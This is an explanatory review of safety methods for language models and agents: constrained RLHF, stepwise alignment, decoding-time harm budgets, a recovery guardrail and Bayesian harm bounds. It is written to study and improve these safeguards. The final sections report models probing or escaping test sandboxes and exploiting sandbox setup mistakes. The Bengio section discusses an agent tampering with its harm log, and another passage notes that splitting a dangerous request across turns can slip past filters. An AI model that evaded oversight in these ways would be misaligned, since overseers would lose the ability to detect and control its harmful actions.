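In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers and, separately, the more harmful one. They also labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. Dai and colleagues used these judgements to train a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The cost model's output is meant to be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. Workers agreed with one another more often when they judged helpfulness and harm separately than when they gave a single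 overall preference.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues found this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. But harmless answers can then offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of $-1$ and one with a cost of $9$ have an average cost of zero.

Safe RLHF is a one-phase method. It measures helpfulness and harm separately but combines them into one score, using an adjustable multiplier to enforce the limit on harm, and it never rules out any answer completely. Even so, three rounds of training reduced the share of harmful answers on the test prompts from 53.08 to 2.45 per cent and made the answers more helpful. The adjustable multiplier balanced the two goals better than any of seven fixed weights on harm.

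Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, train a model for helpfulness first and for safety afterwards. This looks like a two-phase method in reverse, but the result is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\; e^{\,\lambda g(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the original model, $r$ helpfulness, $g$ safety and $\lambda$ the multiplier. Here $\beta$ controls how closely the model must stay to the original. Training for helpfulness supplies one exponential and training for safety supplies the other. Since the order of multiplication doesn't matter, training for safety first would in theory give the same policy.

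An exponential is also never zero, so safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never rules them out. Suppose that after the helpfulness step a harmful answer is 50 times as likely as the only alternative, and the safety step divides those odds by 148. The model still gives the harmful answer 25 per cent of the time.

With GPT-4 as the judge, stepwise training produced models that were both more helpful and less harmful than those from Safe RLHF. The tests used 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 prompts likely to provoke unsafe answers. The order of the steps usually made little difference, as the theory predicts, but the gaps were noticeable at some settings. Wachi and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the policy can break the safety limit, but this bound grows exponentially with the errors in the estimated scores and multiplier.

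### Later work on training

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. According to the paper's own cost model, this method gave safe answers to 919 of 1,172 prompts, compared with 922 for stepwise alignment, so both gave unsafe answers to more than a fifth of the prompts. The fixed-penalty method's answers were more helpful.

Another method, SafeDPO, changes the training data. According to *BSO* (2026), if people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe answer is marked as preferred. This is closer to ranking safety strictly above reward, since an unsafe answer is never ranked above a safe one in the data, however helpful it is. But the trained model can still produce unsafe answers.

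*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its safety limit. Its own method trains a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then runs a separate safety test on the result. The method therefore certifies safety after the search for reward, and only for that model, so a retrained model would need a new test.

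*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the problem to conversations with no fixed end and proves that its two algorithms converge. As with other one-phase methods, convergence guarantees little about the policies used during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every policy run during training, including those run only to collect feedback, to meet the harmlessness limits, and proves that this holds with high probability.

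### A harm budget for each reply

Ji and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and filter its text as it writes. As in the shields that carry a risk budget, they add the remaining budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d,$$

where $c_t$ is the harm score of the latest step, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $d$ is the budget for the whole reply. The budget here limits the accumulated harm score of each reply, not a probability of failure. If it runs out, the reply receives an infinite penalty.

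The main theorem is that if the best policy in this problem has a finite expected cost, it stays within the budget with probability 1. This is because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

This guarantee covers an exact solution, which nobody can compute for a real language model. The practical program, InferenceGuard, searches instead:

1. The language model writes 128 alternative continuations of 32 tokens each.
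2. A continuation fails the check if it has used up the budget or if a critic predicts that the finished reply will.
3. The program keeps the best-scoring quarter and repeats the process from there.
4. If no continuation passes, the program tries once more, avoiding the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed ones. If the second attempt also fails, it carries on with what it has.

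The critic learned from the unmodified language model's replies, so it is in effect a threat function with that model as the baseline policy. The certified set is the set of continuations that pass the check. The last step is a weakness because it lets uncertified text through. A fixed refusal would be an obvious fallback for a chat assistant.

Ji and colleagues tested the program on Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF's starting model, and on Beaver-7B-v3, the model it produced. The penalised search in the table is similar but subtracts a fixed multiple of the harm score.

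| Language model | Method | Replies within budget | Helpfulness score | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | No filter | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Alpaca | Penalised search | 52.4% | 6.69 | 60 |
| Alpaca | InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |
| Beaver | No filter | 75.9% | 5.83 | 1.2 |
| Beaver | Penalised search | 87.4% | 8.63 | 64 |
| Beaver | InferenceGuard with critic | 100% | 10.27 | 39 |

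With Alpaca, about one reply in eleven still went over the budget, so the search fell well short of the theorem's "almost surely" guarantee. With Beaver, no reply in the test went over, but if the test used all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the true failure rate could still be almost 0.1 per cent.

A bigger concern is that the same cost model guided the search and graded the results. The table therefore shows how often replies satisfied the cost model, which may differ from how often they were harmless. In Dai and colleagues' tests, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds matched the human safety labels about 86 per cent of the time. Suppose 20 of the 128 continuations are harmful and the model misses each one with probability 0.14, independently. The chance that at least one harmful continuation passes is then 95 per cent, and the search will choose it if it looks the most helpful.

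A model can also score high on safety while giving unhelpful replies. One competing method kept 98.4 per cent of Beaver's replies within the budget, but its helpfulness score was 0.01, and many of its sample replies were barely coherent.

The theory also assumes that harm scores are never negative, but the average harm score of InferenceGuard's replies was below zero for both language models. A harmless sentence with a negative score adds to the budget, which can allow a more harmful sentence later in the reply. Ji and colleagues leave *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, to future work.

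*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) defines a certified set more directly. Its method learns a safe region with flat sides in the space of the model's internal representations, and can enforce it without retraining the model. Each side can correspond to a different kind of harm, which makes the constraints easier to inspect.

### A guardrail with a recovery policy

Refusing is a poor fallback if the agent is already in danger. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a car speeding toward an obstacle, where an agent that refuses to steer causes the crash. Their guardrail, ReGuard, therefore includes a recovery policy.

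ReGuard adapts the safety value from reachability analysis. The margin $\ell$ measures distance from failure in the world, such as metres to the nearest obstacle or dollars left in a shopping budget. But the guardrail sees only text, so a small language model learns to estimate the safety value from a written description of the situation. Its training uses the equation

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\},$$

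where $z$ is the model's representation of the text so far, and $s'$ and $z'$ are the next state of the world and its representation. The certified set consists of the actions with a positive value. If the agent proposes any other action, ReGuard substitutes the one with the highest value.

The discount factor makes the value easier to learn but makes distant failures count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure, then drops to $-1$ and stays there. The value is positive if the failure is more than about 70 steps away. This matters little in the driving test, which takes around 20 steps, but it could matter for an agent with a long task.

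In that test, a car travels at a constant 10 metres per second and the agent chooses every half-second whether to steer left, right or straight on. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself:

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with exact positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
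| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no special training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed almost as well as the controller that knew the exact positions, though it took 66 hours to train rather than one hour. Learning from actual crashes worked much better than learning from a language model's assessment of each action.

However, ReGuard was too optimistic as a safety check, flagging only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own recovery policy went on to fail. Its safety value assumes the best possible recovery, but the car uses the recovery policy learned in training.

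The same guardrail then protected three other language models of different sizes without retraining, and the cars reached the goal more often than with any competing guardrail. One competitor, based on Meta's Llama Guard, predicted only whether the next move would cause a failure and ended the simulation if so. It had the fewest failures, but a real car at speed can't stop instantly. Adding a good recovery policy to this competitor hardly helped, because the warnings came too late for the car to recover.

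In a shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart's total below 50 dollars by removing at most five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts, and the model ReGuard was built on succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to show much.

In the third test, ReGuard could only give written advice to a simulated driver, played by another language model. Failures fell from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent. When the driver obeyed only advice that sounded urgent, ReGuard put its instructions in capitals, and failures fell from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent. A person might start to ignore the capitals. The test measured whether ReGuard could persuade a driver, not whether it could recognise danger by itself, because it received the correct steering direction from the controller that had exact positions.

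The driving value depends partly on the task, because it requires the car to reach the goal as well as avoid obstacles. A new destination would need a new value. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. Their method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions end in harm, and they say many tasks for AI agents don't yet have one.

### Bounding the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues address the problem that nobody knows the true transition probabilities. They weight many theories of how the world works by how well each fits the evidence, then judge an action by a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic.

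Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder, and three theories fit what it has seen:

| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Chance of harm if true |
|---|---|---|
| The folder holds temporary files | 90% | 0.1% |
| Another program still needs the files | 9% | 2% |
| It holds the only copy of customer records | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of harm is 1.2 per cent, so a guardrail that used the average and had a limit of 3 per cent would allow the deletion. One rule from Bengio and colleagues instead picks the theory with the largest product of probability and harm. Here that is the customer-records theory, so the estimated risk is 90 per cent and the guardrail blocks the deletion.

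They prove that this estimate is eventually at least as high as the true risk if the observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory started with a positive probability. The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed. The independence assumption also rarely holds for agents, because their observations depend on their earlier actions.

A different rule drops the independence assumption. It keeps every theory whose probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of that theory and all the more probable ones, then takes the highest risk among them. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it discards the customer-records theory and estimates a risk of 2 per cent. With $\alpha = 0.005$, it keeps that theory and estimates 90 per cent. The guarantee is

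$$P\big(\text{true risk} \le \text{estimated risk at all times}\big) \ge 1-\delta \quad\text{if}\quad \alpha < \delta \times P(\text{true theory}),$$

where $P(\text{true theory})$ is its probability before any evidence.

This condition can be very strict. The paper's experiment used 1,024 theories, all equally likely at first, so 95 per cent confidence requires $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005. A rich description of the world would contain far more theories, each with a much smaller starting probability.

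The experiment had ten actions with random payouts. A payout above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the run, so high reward and danger went together. When $\alpha$ was small, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. When $\alpha$ was large, explosions were common. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

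Even with a guardrail given the true risks, explosions were frequent when it allowed a 10 per cent risk per action. Over 25 actions that each carry this risk, the chance of at least one explosion is $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 0.93$. Limiting the risk of each action does not prevent safe steps from adding up to an unsafe policy. There is also no recovery policy, so the run ends if the guardrail rejects every action.

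The approach could help where an agent could tamper with the record of harm. One theory might predict harm whenever it happens, and another only when the log records it. The evidence can't distinguish the two while the log works, and if the log fails, the evidence starts to favour the wrong theory. But with a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail very probably keeps both theories until the first failure. If tampering is harm under the correct theory, the guardrail can then block the first attempt.

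Bengio and colleagues did not test the method on a language model. They list six open problems, including how to compute the probabilities of so many theories and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

### Learned definitions, people and the open internet

A filter can still work with any language model if the safety measure is correct and the fallback policy is reliable. The shopping test comes closest to meeting these conditions, since failure is defined by simple arithmetic. A margin for an insult or a breach of privacy is much harder to write down, so designers usually rely on a classifier trained on people's judgements. The safety value, even if calculated exactly, would then measure only the classifier's output.

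The classifier may also have too little information. Safe RLHF deals only with single-turn conversations, so a user could split a request for dangerous instructions into several harmless-looking parts. Text alone also often doesn't show who is asking. Knowing the maximum dose of a medicine is useful to a nurse but may be dangerous for someone who intends to overdose. If both type the same question, a filter with access only to the conversation must treat them alike. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that one text representation can correspond to several real situations, but they treat it as a single estimate to keep the mathematics simple.

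When an agent clicks something on a website, nobody can list every possible outcome. A button labelled "Save" may publish a page, and the site's owner may change what the button does tomorrow. Worst-case guarantees require a complete list of outcomes, while probabilistic guarantees require the outcomes' probabilities to be known or stable enough to learn. A simulated website can meet both requirements, but the resulting guarantees apply only to the simulation.

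Stopping is often a reasonable fallback for an agent, but not when it has cancelled a customer's old booking and still has to make the new one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a human. The classifier is a learned safety measure with stopping as its fallback, which suits a test environment because interrupting a task there does little damage.

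Anthropic also ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent internal evaluations, looking for models that had broken out of a *sandbox*, a walled-off test environment. Among the evaluations run inside its sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach unauthorized outside resources. Models did exploit various mistakes in how the sandboxes were set up, but this did not compromise any outside systems. Unlike a certified set, a sandbox blocks particular routes without measuring how dangerous the remaining actions are, so a mistake in the setup can leave a harmful action available.
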